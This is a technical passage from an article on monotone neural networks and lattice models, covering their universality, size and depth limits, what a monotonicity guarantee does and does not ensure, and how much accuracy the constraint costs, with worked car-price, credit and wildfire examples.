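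For the two-input car lattice, whose slopes never exceed 0.4 and 0.5, a grid spacing of 0.1 keeps the error below 0.09, or €900. This takes 11 × 11 = 121 groups of three planes each.

*Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniëls and Velikova, 2010) extends Sill's results to partially monotone functions, where the planes may slope either way in the free inputs. In the grid construction, each free input needs two steep planes per group, one on either side of the grid point, with a flat floor between them. Each group is then low only near its own value of the free input, so the surface can rise and fall along that input. *Comparison of universal approximators incorporating partial monotonicity by structure* (Minin, Velikova and colleagues, 2010) shows that multi-layer networks made monotone through their weights are also universal approximators of such functions.

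### From planes to lattices

A DLN can copy this construction if its lattices can compute minima and maxima. With simplex interpolation, they can. Sort the inputs from largest to smallest as $x_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge x_{(D)}$, and let $\theta_k$ be the value at the vertex where the $k$ largest inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The lattice outputs

$$(1-x_{(1)})\,\theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\big(x_{(k)}-x_{(k+1)}\big)\,\theta_k + x_{(D)}\,\theta_D.$$

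The weight on the all-ones vertex is the smallest input, so a lattice with the value 1 there and 0 everywhere else outputs the minimum. The weight on the all-zeros vertex is 1 minus the largest input, so a lattice with the value 0 there and 1 everywhere else outputs the maximum. At (0.6, 0.5) the weights are 0.4 on (0, 0), 0.1 on (1, 0) and 0.5 on (1, 1), so the first lattice outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

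You and colleagues give the same values for the minimum. For the maximum, they print a 1 at the first vertex and 0 everywhere else, which appears to be a mistake. Their first vertex is the all-zeros one, so this lattice outputs 1 minus the maximum, or 0.4 in the example, and decreases as the inputs increase.

With the corrected values, the embedding forms the planes, calibrators cut them off at the overall maximum, one lattice per group takes the maximum of that group's planes, and a last lattice takes the minimum across groups. A DLN's embedding can form these planes even though it keeps monotone and free inputs in separate sums, because each sloping plane depends on only one input. The last lattice is a bigger problem, since in the car example it would have 121 inputs and $2^{121}$ vertex values. Taking the minimum in pairs instead requires 120 two-input lattices in seven layers, with 480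 vertex values in total.

The argument depends on simplex interpolation. With multilinear interpolation, the same two lattices output 0.30 and 0.80 at (0.6, 0.5), instead of the minimum, 0.5, and the maximum, 0.6. You et al. used multilinear interpolation in all their experiments, so their proof doesn't cover the networks they tested.

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't even approximate the maximum of two inputs. In these networks, the slope in one input can never fall when another input rises. The maximum breaks this rule. If a score is the better of two exam results, 0.6 and 0.5, its slope in the first result is 1, and raising the second result to 0.7 reduces that slope to 0. Convexity isn't the obstacle, because the maximum is convex.

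### Four layers of thresholds

A *threshold unit* outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Daniëls and Velikova showed that networks of such units with non-negative weights are universal, but their construction needs $D+1$ layers for $D$ inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman prove in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that four layers are enough for any number of inputs.

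A monotone threshold network with two layers cannot represent every monotone function. Suppose the output should be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Units that are on at (0, 0) are on at all four points, so they only add a constant. Some other unit must switch on at (1, 1), so its two weights add up to at least its threshold. Twice the larger weight is then also at least the threshold, so the unit is on at (2, 0) or (0, 2) as well, and the output there is too high. Mikulincer and Reichman leave out (0, 0) and assume that the output has no constant term. If a constant is allowed, (0, 0) is necessary, because a network can fit the other three points by adding two units, one that is on when $x[1] \ge 1$ and one that is on when $x[2] \ge 1$, and subtracting 1.

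Their four-layer network uses $n$ examples, sorted from lowest to highest outcome. The first layer has $Dn$ units, each testing whether $x$ is at least as high as one example on one input. In the second layer, unit $i$ is on if $x$ passes all the tests for example $i$. In the third, unit $k$ is on if any second-layer unit from $k$ upwards is on. The last layer adds up the increases in outcome from one example to the next for the third-layer units that are on. The result is the highest outcome among the examples that $x$ matches or exceeds on every input.

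For example, suppose the recorded cars are at (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), with prices of €2,000, €4,000 and €5,000. A car at (0.7, 0.7) is higher than the first two in both coordinates but higher than the third in only one, so the network predicts €4,000. The network needs $(D+2)n = 12$ units.

To approximate a function $f$, the network uses the values of $f$ on a grid as its examples. Suppose $f$ is *$L$-Lipschitz*, meaning that it never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. A grid spacing of $\varepsilon/(L\sqrt{D})$ then keeps the error within $\varepsilon$, and the number of units is

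$$(D+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}.$$

With $L = 1$, this gives:

| Inputs | Units for an error of 0.1 | Units for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | about 26,000 | about 208,000 |
| 4 | 960,000 | about 15 million |
| 5 | about 39 million | about 1.3 billion |
| 10 | about $10^{16}$ | about $10^{19}$ |

The construction uses more units than necessary even for simple functions. The car lattice has $L \approx 0.64$, so approximating it to within €1,000 takes about 330 units, whereas the lattice itself has four vertex values. Mikulincer and Reichman also tested their networks on the distance of a point from the origin. With six inputs and a grid of 4,096 points, the network had 32,768 units, and the largest error they found was about 0.70 for a function that ranges from 0 to 2.45.

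Some of this extra size is unavoidable. If $n$ examples form a chain in which each is at least as high as the last on every input, units can only switch on as $x$ moves up the chain. Each new outcome requires at least one more unit, so the first layer needs about $n$ units. Unconstrained threshold networks can fit $n$ well-separated points with on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ units.

Sartor and colleagues extend the four-layer result to networks that alternate ReLU with its mirror image, and to ReLU networks with non-positive weights. Previously, the theory for Runje and Shankaranarayana's networks required more layers as the number of inputs grew, although a few layers had worked well in practice. A DLN can also approximate threshold units, because a weighted sum followed by a steep calibrator jumps from 0 to 1 almost as sharply. With enough of these layers, a DLN can approximate any monotone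 function, whichever interpolation it uses. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether three layers of threshold units would be enough.

### When unconstrained networks are much smaller

Unconstrained networks can also need enormously many units to represent an arbitrary function of many inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman used Boolean circuits, which compute yes-or-no answers from yes-or-no inputs, to find out whether monotonicity itself makes networks larger. *The Story of Sunflowers* (2025) describes a monotone circuit as one with only AND and OR gates, while a general circuit can also use NOT.

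Suppose a manager wants to assign $n$ workers to $n$ jobs, one worker per job. The $n^2$ inputs record who can do which job, and the function outputs yes if a complete assignment exists. Learning a new skill can't turn a yes into a no, so the function is monotone and a circuit can compute it without NOT gates. But the fast methods for this problem rely on steps that aren't monotone. One fills the table of possible pairings with random numbers and checks whether its determinant is zero, which involves subtraction.

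General circuits for this problem need a number of gates that grows only as a power of $n$. Cavalar, Göös and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching*, prove that monotone circuits need at least $2^{n^{1/3-o(1)}}$ gates, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. The best earlier bound, from 1985, was $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any power of $n$ but much more slowly than the new bound.

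To apply such results to networks, Mikulincer and Reichman first extend the yes-or-no function to inputs between 0 and 1. In the staffing example, each input becomes the probability that a worker can do a job, independently of the others, and the output becomes the probability that a complete assignment exists. The extended function interpolates multilinearly between the yes-or-no answers, so it is a monotone lattice with $2^{n^2}$ vertex values.

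Suppose a small network of monotone threshold units differed from this function by less than ½ everywhere. Rounding its output would give the correct answer for every yes-or-no input. A moderate number of AND and OR gates can replace each threshold unit, so the result would be a small monotone circuit for this function, which can't exist. An unconstrained network, by contrast, can draw many random sets of skills with the given probabilities, run the fast method on each and average the answers. One fixed list of random numbers works for all inputs, so the network doesn't need any randomness.

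Mikulincer and Reichman apply this argument to a graph function that Éva Tardos introduced in 1988, for which an exponential bound was already known. Any monotone threshold network that comes within ½ of the function's extension needs at least $e^{D^\alpha}$ units, for some $\alpha > 0$. An unconstrained network can approximate the extension to any fixed error with a number of units polynomial in $D$. With the bound of Cavalar and colleagues, the same argument gives an exponential gap for the staffing problem.

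The theorem applies only if every unit is monotone. Liu and colleagues allow negative weights and prove the network monotone after training, and such a network could be small even for these functions. The theorem also covers only threshold units, and Mikulincer and Reichman expect sigmoids to require new ideas.

The restriction can cost depth as well as size. Let $x_n$ be the orders that a warehouse receives on day $n$ minus those it can ship. The backlog is

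$$m_n = \max(0,\ x_n + m_{n-1}), \qquad m_0 = 0.$$

Bakaev and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with non-negative weights needs $n$ ReLU layers to compute this exactly, while an unconstrained network needs only two for any number of days.

### Problems with ten to a hundred inputs

The unit counts in the table above assume a construction that must work for every function with a given $L$. Most tabular problems have more structure. Suppose the outcome is a sum of ten increasing curves, one per input, each with a slope of at most 0.316, so $L$ is at most 1. A staircase with 15 steps can approximate each curve to within 0.01, so 150 threshold units can approximate the sum to within 0.1, compared with about $10^{16}$ units in the table. Interactions require more units, but if they involve only two or three inputs at a time, the number of units needed depends mainly on the size of those groups.

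The separation result is also of little use for problems of this size. A staffing problem with 100 inputs has ten workers, and $2^{10^{1/3}}$ is about 4, so the lower bound rules out almost nothing. Even ignoring the $o(1)$ term, the bound reaches a million gates only at about 8,000 workers, or 64 million inputs. A fairly small monotone circuit also exists for ten workers. *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (2026) describes a circuit with on the order of $n2^n$ operations for a version of the problem that seeks the most valuable assignment. The circuit adds one worker at a time and keeps a result for every set of jobs that the workers so far could fill. With AND and OR gates, the same method answers the yes-or-no question for ten workers using about 10,000 gates.

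At this scale, the data and the training are more likely than the lack of negative weights to limit a universal monotone network. Igel (2023) points out in *Smooth Monotonic Networks* that the four-layer network reproduces its examples only if they are in monotone order. Noisy records usually aren't. For example, no monotone function could fit all the Den Bosch house prices, because 78 pairs were out of order.

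Training can also fail to find a good network when one exists. Igel trained min-max networks with 36 planes on three simple functions of one input, using 100 slightly noisy examples each time. In 63 runs, no trained network used more than five of its planes on the test inputs. The median was three, and seven runs used only one. Igel's smooth version had the lowest median test error on all three functions. It is also universal, because its smooth maximum of $k$ values exceeds the true maximum by at most $\ln(k)/\beta$, which approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

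## What exactly does the guarantee cover?

A hard monotonicity constraint gives the same guarantee however many functions the model can represent. *If two cases differ in only one constrained input, the model never puts their outputs in the wrong order.* This holds for every combination of inputs the model accepts, including those far from any training example. For a lattice, the guarantee follows from the ordering rule for vertex values and does not depend on the training data.

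A test can't establish as much as the guarantee does. Suppose a lender checks 10,000 random pairs of applicants who differ only in income and finds no violations. The lender can then be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a million such pairs could still include about 300 violations. The estimate also applies only to applicants like those in the test.

The measured rate also depends on how the tester measures it. Kriuk moves input $j$ up and down by a small step $h$ and computes

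$$D_j(x) = f(x + h\,e_j) - f(x - h\,e_j),$$

where $e_j$ indicates that only input $j$ changes. The violation rate is the share of cases in which $D_j(x)$ has the wrong sign. The step is 5% of the distance between the input's quartiles, and Kriuk leaves out responses smaller than a thousandth of the output's range. Suppose the middle half of used cars have between 60,000 and 140,000 km. The step is then 4,000 km, so each test compares prices 8,000 km apart. If the predicted price rises by €300 between 99,000 and 101,000 km and falls by €100 per 1,000 km everywhere else, every comparison shows a fall. The measured violation rate is zero, but the model isn't monotone.

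The difference between a guarantee and a test matters most where data are missing. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) describes networks trained on noisy samples of $\log(x)$, with a gap in the middle of the data in one case and at the end in another. Unconstrained networks stopped being monotone in these gaps, and beyond the last data point, the noise in the final one or two examples largely determined their predictions. A network with a built-in constraint stayed monotone in both cases. Monotonicity also keeps the output in the middle gap between the model's values on either side, but past the end of the data it only prevents the output from falling below the model's value at the last point.

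Gupta and colleagues saw a practical effect of this when they trained models to rank videos. On a test set of past clicks, the unconstrained model was about 0.5% more accurate. In live experiments, where the models had to rank all videos, the constrained ones did better on measures of user engagement. The click data came only from videos that had ranked highly before. Gupta and colleagues think fitting the dense regions of the data more closely made the unconstrained model behave less sensibly in the sparse ones.

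A guarantee that comes from a model's construction also holds after retraining, because training can only produce monotone models. A proof about a finished network covers only that network, so someone has to repeat it after every update. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* extends the guarantee by construction to random predictions. One way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to repeat a prediction many times, switching off different random parts of the network each time. If the network's weights are non-negative, each reduced network is still monotone, since multiplying a weight by zero or a positive number can't make it negative. But the guarantee applies when comparing two cases only if both go through the same reduced network.

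### Two corners instead of a whole region

Suppose a model is increasing in all its inputs, and we know only that each input lies in some interval. The possible cases then form a box. Let $a$ be the corner with the lowest value of every input and $b$ the corner with the highest. For every $x$ in the box,

$$f(a) \le f(x) \le f(b),$$

because we can get from $a$ to $x$, and then from $x$ to $b$, by raising one input at a time. If the model is decreasing in some input, $a$ takes the highest value of that input and $b$ the lowest.

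For example, suppose a car has between 80,000 and 120,000 km, and its safety rating is between two and four stars. In the car lattice with the polynomial $0.1 + 0.3x[1] + 0.4x[2] + 0.1x[1]x[2]$, the output is 0.396 at the worst corner, (0.4, 0.4), and 0.628 at the best, (0.8, 0.6), so the price is between €3,960 and €6,280. If a bank lends only against cars worth at least €3,500, evaluating the worst corner is enough to prove that this car qualifies. An unconstrained model can have its highest and lowest outputs anywhere in the box. With 20 inputs, a box has about a million corners, and checking all of them still wouldn't rule out a lower price in the interior.

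In a partially monotone model, two evaluations bound the output for only one setting of the inputs that have no monotonicity constraint. If the car's age is also uncertain and is one of those inputs, we need the lowest value of $f(a)$ and the highest value of $f(b)$ over all possible ages. This still means searching over only one input instead of three.

The same reasoning can identify which inputs are enough to settle a decision. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, prove that if a monotone classifier assigns the same class to $a$ and $b$, it assigns that class throughout the box. Their example is a model of student grades. The score is the higher of two numbers, a research project mark and the weighted sum

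$$0.3 \times \text{quiz} + 0.6 \times \text{exam} + 0.1 \times \text{homework}.$$

All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and no project scores 9.5. If the quiz mark could be anything, the lowest possible score would be 6.5, which is a C, so the explanation has to include the quiz. Letting the exam mark vary instead could lower the grade to an E. The student gets an A whether the homework mark is 0 or 10, and the same is true of the project. The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A by themselves. Finding this took two evaluations per input. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires the classifier to be monotone in every input.

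### Proving that a system stays safe

Alavi and colleagues use corner checks to verify the safety certificates described earlier, for systems such as road networks. The system must be monotone, meaning that raising values in one state never lowers any value in the next. The unsafe states must be *upper-closed*, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. Alavi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists, so searching only among monotone functions excludes no safe system.

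In its simplest form, a certificate is a function $B$ with three thresholds, $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$, that meets three conditions:

- $B(x) \le \gamma$ for every starting state;
- $B(x) \ge \eta$ for every unsafe state;
- whenever $B(x) \le \delta$, the next state also has a value of at most $\delta$.

Corner checks can verify these conditions for a road that holds up to 50 cars. Every minute, half of the cars leave and ten more arrive. The road starts with at most ten cars, and 40 or more cause congestion. Let $B$ be the number of cars, with thresholds of 10, 30 and 40, and let the boxes be 0–10, 10–40 and 40–50. $B$ is 10 at the highest starting state and 40 at the lowest congested state, so the first two conditions hold. The third condition matters only in boxes where $B$ is at most 30 at the lowest state, which excludes the last box. The highest states of the other two boxes, 10 and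 40 cars, lead to 15 and 30 cars. Every other state in these boxes leads to fewer cars than the highest one does, so $B$ never exceeds 30 and the road never becomes congested.

For large systems, Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network as the certificate until it meets every corner condition exactly. They need only a simulator that computes the next state, not the system's equations. If training fails, they can divide the boxes further or let the third condition cover several steps at once. In a traffic model with two road segments, certification under the one-step condition failed with four boxes and succeeded only with 103,000. With a 100-step condition, four boxes were enough, and the whole process took 0.05 seconds.

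Their method needs few simulator runs even for systems with many variables. A model of two interacting populations took nine samples and 5.2 seconds, and a model of 100 populations took 107 samples and 10.1 seconds. Two earlier methods certified the two-population model but could not certify a three-population model, even after 12 hours. A traffic model with 1,000 variables took 151,001 samples and about nine minutes, and a network of 13,659 oscillators took 13,666 samples and 13 minutes. The type of monotone network also mattered, since neither a network with non-negative weights nor a classical min-max network produced a certificate within 12 hours for the traffic model or for a model of 2,000 populations.

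These proofs hold only if the system is monotone, which the method does not check. The unsafe states must also be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable in an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. This suits congestion but excludes a chemical reactor that is dangerous when too hot or too cold. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes can stay fixed.

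### What the guarantee leaves open

A model that ignores a constrained input still satisfies the constraint, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the input has any effect. The data determine the size of any effect it does have. Suppose one credit model gives two applicants default risks of 20% and 40%, and another model squares these numbers, giving 4% and 16%. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so both models satisfy the same monotonicity constraints. If 20% and 40% of such applicants default, only the first model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. A model can contain calibrators and still be badly calibrated in this sense.

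Monotonicity in one input also doesn't restrict the free inputs. If colour is free, two cars that differ only in colour can have very different estimates, even though the estimate falls with distance for every colour. The guarantee doesn't make the model's response a causal effect either, as the example of grades and study hours showed.

Calibrators also make the response flat outside their range. If the last knot for distance is at 200,000 km, the calibrator gives 250,000 and 400,000 km the same output as 200,000, so all three cars get the same price. The model is still monotone there, but it can't rank the cars. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports a similar problem with monotone tree ensembles on simulated risk data. Their scores went flat when the test values went beyond the training range, while a model whose last step was strictly increasing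 could still rank the cases.

### When one change moves several inputs

The guarantee describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed, but many real changes move several inputs together. Suppose a credit score is

$$600 + 10 \times \text{accounts in good standing} + 5 \times \text{average account age in years}.$$

The score increases with both the number of accounts a customer has and the average age of those accounts. A customer with three accounts that are 8, 10 and 12 years old has an average account age of 10 years and a score of 680. Opening a new account raises the number of accounts to four but lowers their average age to 7.5 years, so the score falls to 677.5.

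This doesn't violate either constraint, because the new record is higher in one input and lower in the other. A bank that tells customers "more accounts in good standing never lower your score" describes the model correctly, but a customer may reasonably take it as advice to open an account. To check that advice, the bank has to add a new account to the customer's record, recalculate every input and compare the two scores.

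### Testing the score and testing the pipeline

Most systems compute some of a model's inputs from the raw data, and these steps can also break a guarantee that holds for the model itself. Kriuk therefore distinguishes the violation rate of the model's score from the *end-to-end* rate, which includes all preprocessing.

Imagine a pricing system that receives a car's age and distance driven and computes a third input, kilometres per year. The model is

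$$\text{price} = 10{,}000 - 0.03 \times \text{km} + 0.2 \times \text{km per year}.$$

The score decreases with kilometres, while kilometres per year is an unconstrained input with a positive effect. A five-year-old car with 100,000 km has 20,000 km per year and a price of €11,000. If a test of the score raises the distance to 110,000 km but keeps kilometres per year at 20,000, the price falls by €300. An end-to-end test changes the odometer reading and recomputes both inputs, so the car now has 22,000 km per year and its price rises by €100.

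One step in Kriuk's wildfire models could have caused this kind of violation. The models constrained four weather inputs but not sunlight. Before training, Kriuk subtracted the part of sunlight that the weather inputs could predict, so a change in temperature also changed the adjusted sunlight value, which could raise or lower the prediction. End-to-end tests found no violations in any of the constrained models, but they checked only some inputs, whereas the constraint on the score itself holds for every input.

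The guarantee extends to the raw data only if every path from a raw input to the score preserves the right direction. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* applies this stricter standard to credit histories. Averages, maxima and the number of months above a limit can't fall when the amount owed in any month rises, so a monotone model that uses only these summaries is also monotone in the amount owed each month.

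Many summaries now in use fail this test, including trends, changes in balance and the number of months since the last missed payment. Suppose a customer used 20%, 30% and 40% of a credit limit over three months, a trend of ten percentage points per month. If the customer had used 40% in the first month instead, the trend would be zero. A model in which risk rises with the trend would give a lower risk to someone who had borrowed more. Excluding trends prevents this but discards information that helps predict defaults.

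### The score or only the decision?

A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants may not need a monotone score. Suppose it accepts scores of at least 0.5, and a model gives the following scores to four applicants who differ only in income:

| Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 0.30 | Reject |
| €30,000 | 0.25 | Reject |
| €40,000 | 0.60 | Accept |
| €50,000 | 0.55 | Accept |

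The score falls in two places as income rises, but no applicant loses a loan by earning more. Gupta and colleagues point out that constraining the whole score is stricter than necessary for a classifier. They leave open how to constrain only the decision and whether doing so would be more useful in practice.

A constraint on the decision alone would let the model fit the data more freely on each side of the threshold. The corner method of Marques-Silva and colleagues would still work, because it uses only the predicted class. But the guarantee would hold at only one threshold. If the lender raised it to 0.58, the applicant with €40,000 would get a loan and the one with €50,000 wouldn't. Requiring monotone decisions at every threshold is equivalent to requiring a monotone score, because whenever a score falls, some threshold lies between the higher and the lower value. A decision-only constraint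 would suit a lender with a fixed threshold, but not one that also uses the score to set interest rates or expects to change its threshold later.

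## How much accuracy does the constraint cost?

The *accuracy loss* from a constraint is the lowest error a type of model can reach with the constraint minus the lowest error it can reach without it. This loss is never negative, because an unconstrained model can also be monotone. But training on a limited number of noisy examples rarely finds the best possible model, and a constrained model sometimes predicts new cases better than an unconstrained model of the same type. Whether it does depends largely on how much data there is and whether the domain knowledge behind the constraint is right.

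### Bias and variance

Apart from noise in the outcomes, prediction error has two parts. *Variance* is the part that changes from one training sample to another, and *bias* is the part that remains on average over many samples. A correct constraint reduces variance because it rules out functions that could only fit noise, but a wrong constraint rules out the true function, which adds bias that more data can't remove.

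Suppose we want to estimate the average price of a car at 80,000 km and at 100,000 km. Individual prices vary around each average with a standard deviation of €1,000, and the true averages differ by €400. Without a constraint, we estimate each average by the mean of the recorded prices. With the constraint, the estimate for 100,000 km may not exceed the one for 80,000 km. If the two means are in the wrong order, we replace both with their midpoint, as isotonic regression does.

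The prior is right if the cars with 100,000 km are worth €400 less. It is wrong if they are worth €400 more, perhaps because the manufacturer replaces every gearbox at 90,000 km. If prices are normally distributed, the root mean squared errors are:

| Records at each distance | No constraint | Constraint, prior right | Constraint, prior wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €354 | €325 | €349 |
| 100 | €100 | €100 | €212 |

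With eight records, even the wrong constraint helps slightly, because averaging two noisy estimates reduces variance more than it increases bias. With nine or more, the wrong constraint increases the error. With 100 records, it more than doubles the error, while the right constraint makes almost no difference because the two means are nearly always in the right order already.

This is consistent with the earlier result of Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, whose expert-chosen signs helped most when there were fewer than ten training examples. In flexible models, a constraint can sometimes reduce bias as well as variance. Gupta and colleagues cite 2009 simulations by Dugas and colleagues, with four inputs and 400 training examples, in which enforcing monotonicity lowered both.

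### Google's experiments in 2016

Gupta and colleagues, who all worked at Google, compared monotone lattices with unconstrained models on several of the company's own tasks. Three of them were classification problems:

| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Inputs (constrained) | Monotone lattice | Unconstrained lattice | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business matching | 8,000 | 4,000 | 9 (7) | 81.9% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
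| Ad–query matching | 235,996 | 58,224 | 5 (5) | 78.7% | – | 78.8% |
| Web page rendering | 20,000 | 2,500 | 16 (15) | 63.0% | – | 61.3% |

Only the business-matching study isolates the effect of the constraint. Removing it lowered accuracy by a statistically significant half a percentage point, or about 20 of the 4,000 test pairs. Gupta and colleagues attribute the constrained model's advantage to reduced overfitting, since the training set was small and many of its examples were hard to classify. However, they tuned the model's settings with the constraint and reused those settings without it. An unconstrained lattice with a stronger smoothing penalty might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

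In the ad–query study, the difference of 0.1 points wasn't significant. In the rendering study, the monotone lattice's lead of 1.7 points was significant, and Gupta and colleagues again suggest that the constraints prevented overfitting. But a lattice and a random forest differ in much more than monotonicity. In another of their studies, with 1.6 million training examples, a lattice without constraints was 0.4 points more accurate than a random forest, so some of the lead in the rendering study may come from the lattice itself.

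In their largest study, the constraint lowered test accuracy. The task was to predict which of two YouTube videos a user would rather watch next, given the one they had just watched. The lattice had 12 inputs, all constrained, with three grid points each, for a total of 531,441 vertex values. There were 400 million training pairs and 25 million test pairs, and each pair included a video that a user had clicked. In half the pairs, the other video was the one listed directly above the clicked video, which the user had probably noticed and skipped. In the rest, the other video was one the existing system had ranked ten places below the clicked video, so that the new model wouldn't change the rankings more than necessary.

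The unconstrained lattice was about 0.5% more accurate on the test pairs, but the constrained models did better in live use. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to sampling bias, because the clicks came only from videos that had already ranked highly. Each vertex value in a lattice affects the output throughout the neighbouring cells, so unconstrained training can distort a value in a sparse region to fit a dense region slightly better. This distortion improves accuracy on a test set with the same bias, but the live system has to rank every video, including those in the sparse regions.

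The explanation is plausible, but Gupta and colleagues published no figures from the live experiments, so the gain can't be compared with the 0.5% loss. The constraints may also have helped because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, people tend to click on familiar videos even though they want fresh ones in the long run, and a constraint can favour fresh videos where the clicks don't.

The training method can also cause a measured loss of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues sometimes divided the training among 100 machines and averaged the resulting lattices. This slightly improved accuracy without constraints, but with constraints the averaged lattices needed more data to match the accuracy of a lattice trained on one machine. A likely reason is that each lattice had ties, or equal values, between different neighbouring vertices. Averaging turns most of these ties into small increases, so the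 averaged lattice is steeper in places than the data require.

### The price can't exceed the ablation gap

A loss of 0.5% is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. In August 2026, Kriuk derived an upper limit on this loss from the fact that a model is monotone in any input it doesn't use.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of functions that a type of model can represent. Let $\mathcal{H}^{\sigma}$ be those that satisfy a set of monotonicity constraints, and $\mathcal{H}^{0}$ those that ignore the constrained inputs. Since a function that ignores an input satisfies any monotonicity constraint on it,

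$$\mathcal{H}^{0} \subseteq \mathcal{H}^{\sigma} \subseteq \mathcal{H}.$$

Write $R^*$ for the lowest error that any function in a set achieves. Adding functions to a set can't raise its lowest error, so

$$R^*(\mathcal{H}) \le R^*(\mathcal{H}^{\sigma}) \le R^*(\mathcal{H}^{0}).$$

Subtracting $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ gives

$$0 \;\le\; \underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H}^{\sigma}) - R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{price}} \;\le\; \underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H}^{0}) - R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{ablation gap}}.$$

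The *ablation gap* is the error added by removing the constrained inputs from the model. If the best credit model misclassifies 10% of applicants and the best model without income misclassifies 12%, requiring the predicted risk to fall with income can add at most two percentage points of error. The same limit applies even to the implausible requirement that risk must rise with income.

The proof works for any measure of error, as long as the measure stays the same throughout. It also covers other shape constraints that a constant function satisfies, such as diminishing returns or a single peak, and soft penalties that are zero for models that ignore the inputs. The proof only requires that the model can ignore an input. A decision tree can do this by never splitting on it, and a lattice by having equal values at any two vertices that differ only in that input.

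The accuracy lost to the constraint reaches the limit when the prior is completely wrong. Suppose the only input is 0 for half of all cases and 1 for the rest, and the outcome is always the opposite of the input. A classifier that must be increasing can do no better than give every case the same answer, which is wrong half the time. A classifier that ignores the input does equally well, so the accuracy lost to the constraint and the ablation gap are both ½.

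Kriuk therefore recommends comparing the accuracy lost to the constraint with the gap. A loss close to the gap suggests that the prior conflicts with the data. A loss far below a large gap is weak evidence that the prior is right. When the gap is close to zero, even a wrong constraint on those inputs reduces accuracy only slightly, so a small loss gives no information about the prior.

The gap can be close to zero even for an important input if the free inputs carry the same information. For example, a model of car prices might include both distance driven and the number of services, where garages service cars every 15,000 km. Removing distance would hardly affect accuracy, because the number of services almost determines the distance. We could then require the price to *rise* with distance with almost no loss of accuracy, because the model would use the number of services instead. Kriuk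 calls this effect *shielding*.

### The wildfire experiment

Kriuk measured the effect using *boosted trees* on 26,681 fire records from Europe and Asia. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it. The models classified fires as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires, in increasing order of severity. The textbook constraints required predicted severity to rise with temperature and wind speed and to fall with humidity and precipitation. Latitude and longitude were unconstrained.

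The score was the macro-$F_1$. A class has a high $F_1$ score if the model finds most of its members and rarely puts other cases in it, and the macro-$F_1$ is the average over the classes, with 1 as the best possible value. The next table gives the results with the textbook constraints when Kriuk divided the records into training and test sets at random:

| Free inputs | Unconstrained | Constrained | Without weather | Ablation gap | Price |
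|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.8316 | 0.7815 | 0.7028 | 0.1288 | 0.0501 |
| None | 0.7358 | 0.3842 | 0.3132 | 0.4226 | 0.3516 |

The same four constraints reduced accuracy seven times as much when the model didn't have the coordinates. They also removed 83% of the value of the weather inputs, compared with 39% when the model had the coordinates. Kriuk repeated the comparison with directions estimated from the training data instead of taken from textbooks, and the accuracy losses were similar to the first ones, at 0.0473 with coordinates and 0.3470 without.

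The accuracy lost to the constraints is so close to the ablation gap that it suggests the constraints don't suit this task. This may be because the classes depend partly on who controls a fire, whereas the textbook rules describe how weather affects its intensity.

Macro-$F_1$ also inflates the loss of accuracy, because controlled burns count for a third of the score but make up only 333 of the records. Without coordinates, the constraints lowered the $F_1$ for controlled burns from 0.597 to zero and for uncontrolled burns from 0.646 to 0.211. For wildfires, which make up 89% of the records, $F_1$ fell only from 0.964 to 0.941.

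#### How the data are split

A random split puts fires from the same area in both the training and the test set, so a model can do well by remembering places. To prevent this, Kriuk also divided the map into square blocks and kept each block entirely in one set or the other. A block of 2° measures about 220 km from north to south. With coordinates as free inputs and the textbook constraints, the results were:

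| Split | Unconstrained | Constrained | Without weather | Ablation gap | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8316 | 0.7815 | 0.7028 | 0.1288 | 0.0501 |
| 1° blocks | 0.6534 | 0.6061 | 0.5592 | 0.0942 | 0.0473 |
| 2° blocks | 0.6029 | 0.5886 | 0.5602 | 0.0427 | 0.0143 |
| 5° blocks | 0.5854 | 0.5846 | 0.5670 | 0.0184 | 0.0008 |
| 10° blocks | 0.5218 | 0.5419 | 0.5168 | 0.0050 | −0.0201 |

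As the blocks grew, the weather inputs lost more of their value than the coordinates did, even though the nearest training example was further away. From 1° to 10° blocks, the score of a model with only weather inputs fell from 0.5686 to 0.4410, while the score with only coordinates fell from 0.5592 to 0.5168. The ablation gap almost vanished, which left little room for the constraints to reduce accuracy. A researcher who used only 5° blocks could correctly calculate no loss from the constraints, while one who used a random split could correctly calculate a loss of 0.05.

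#### The smallest difference an experiment can resolve
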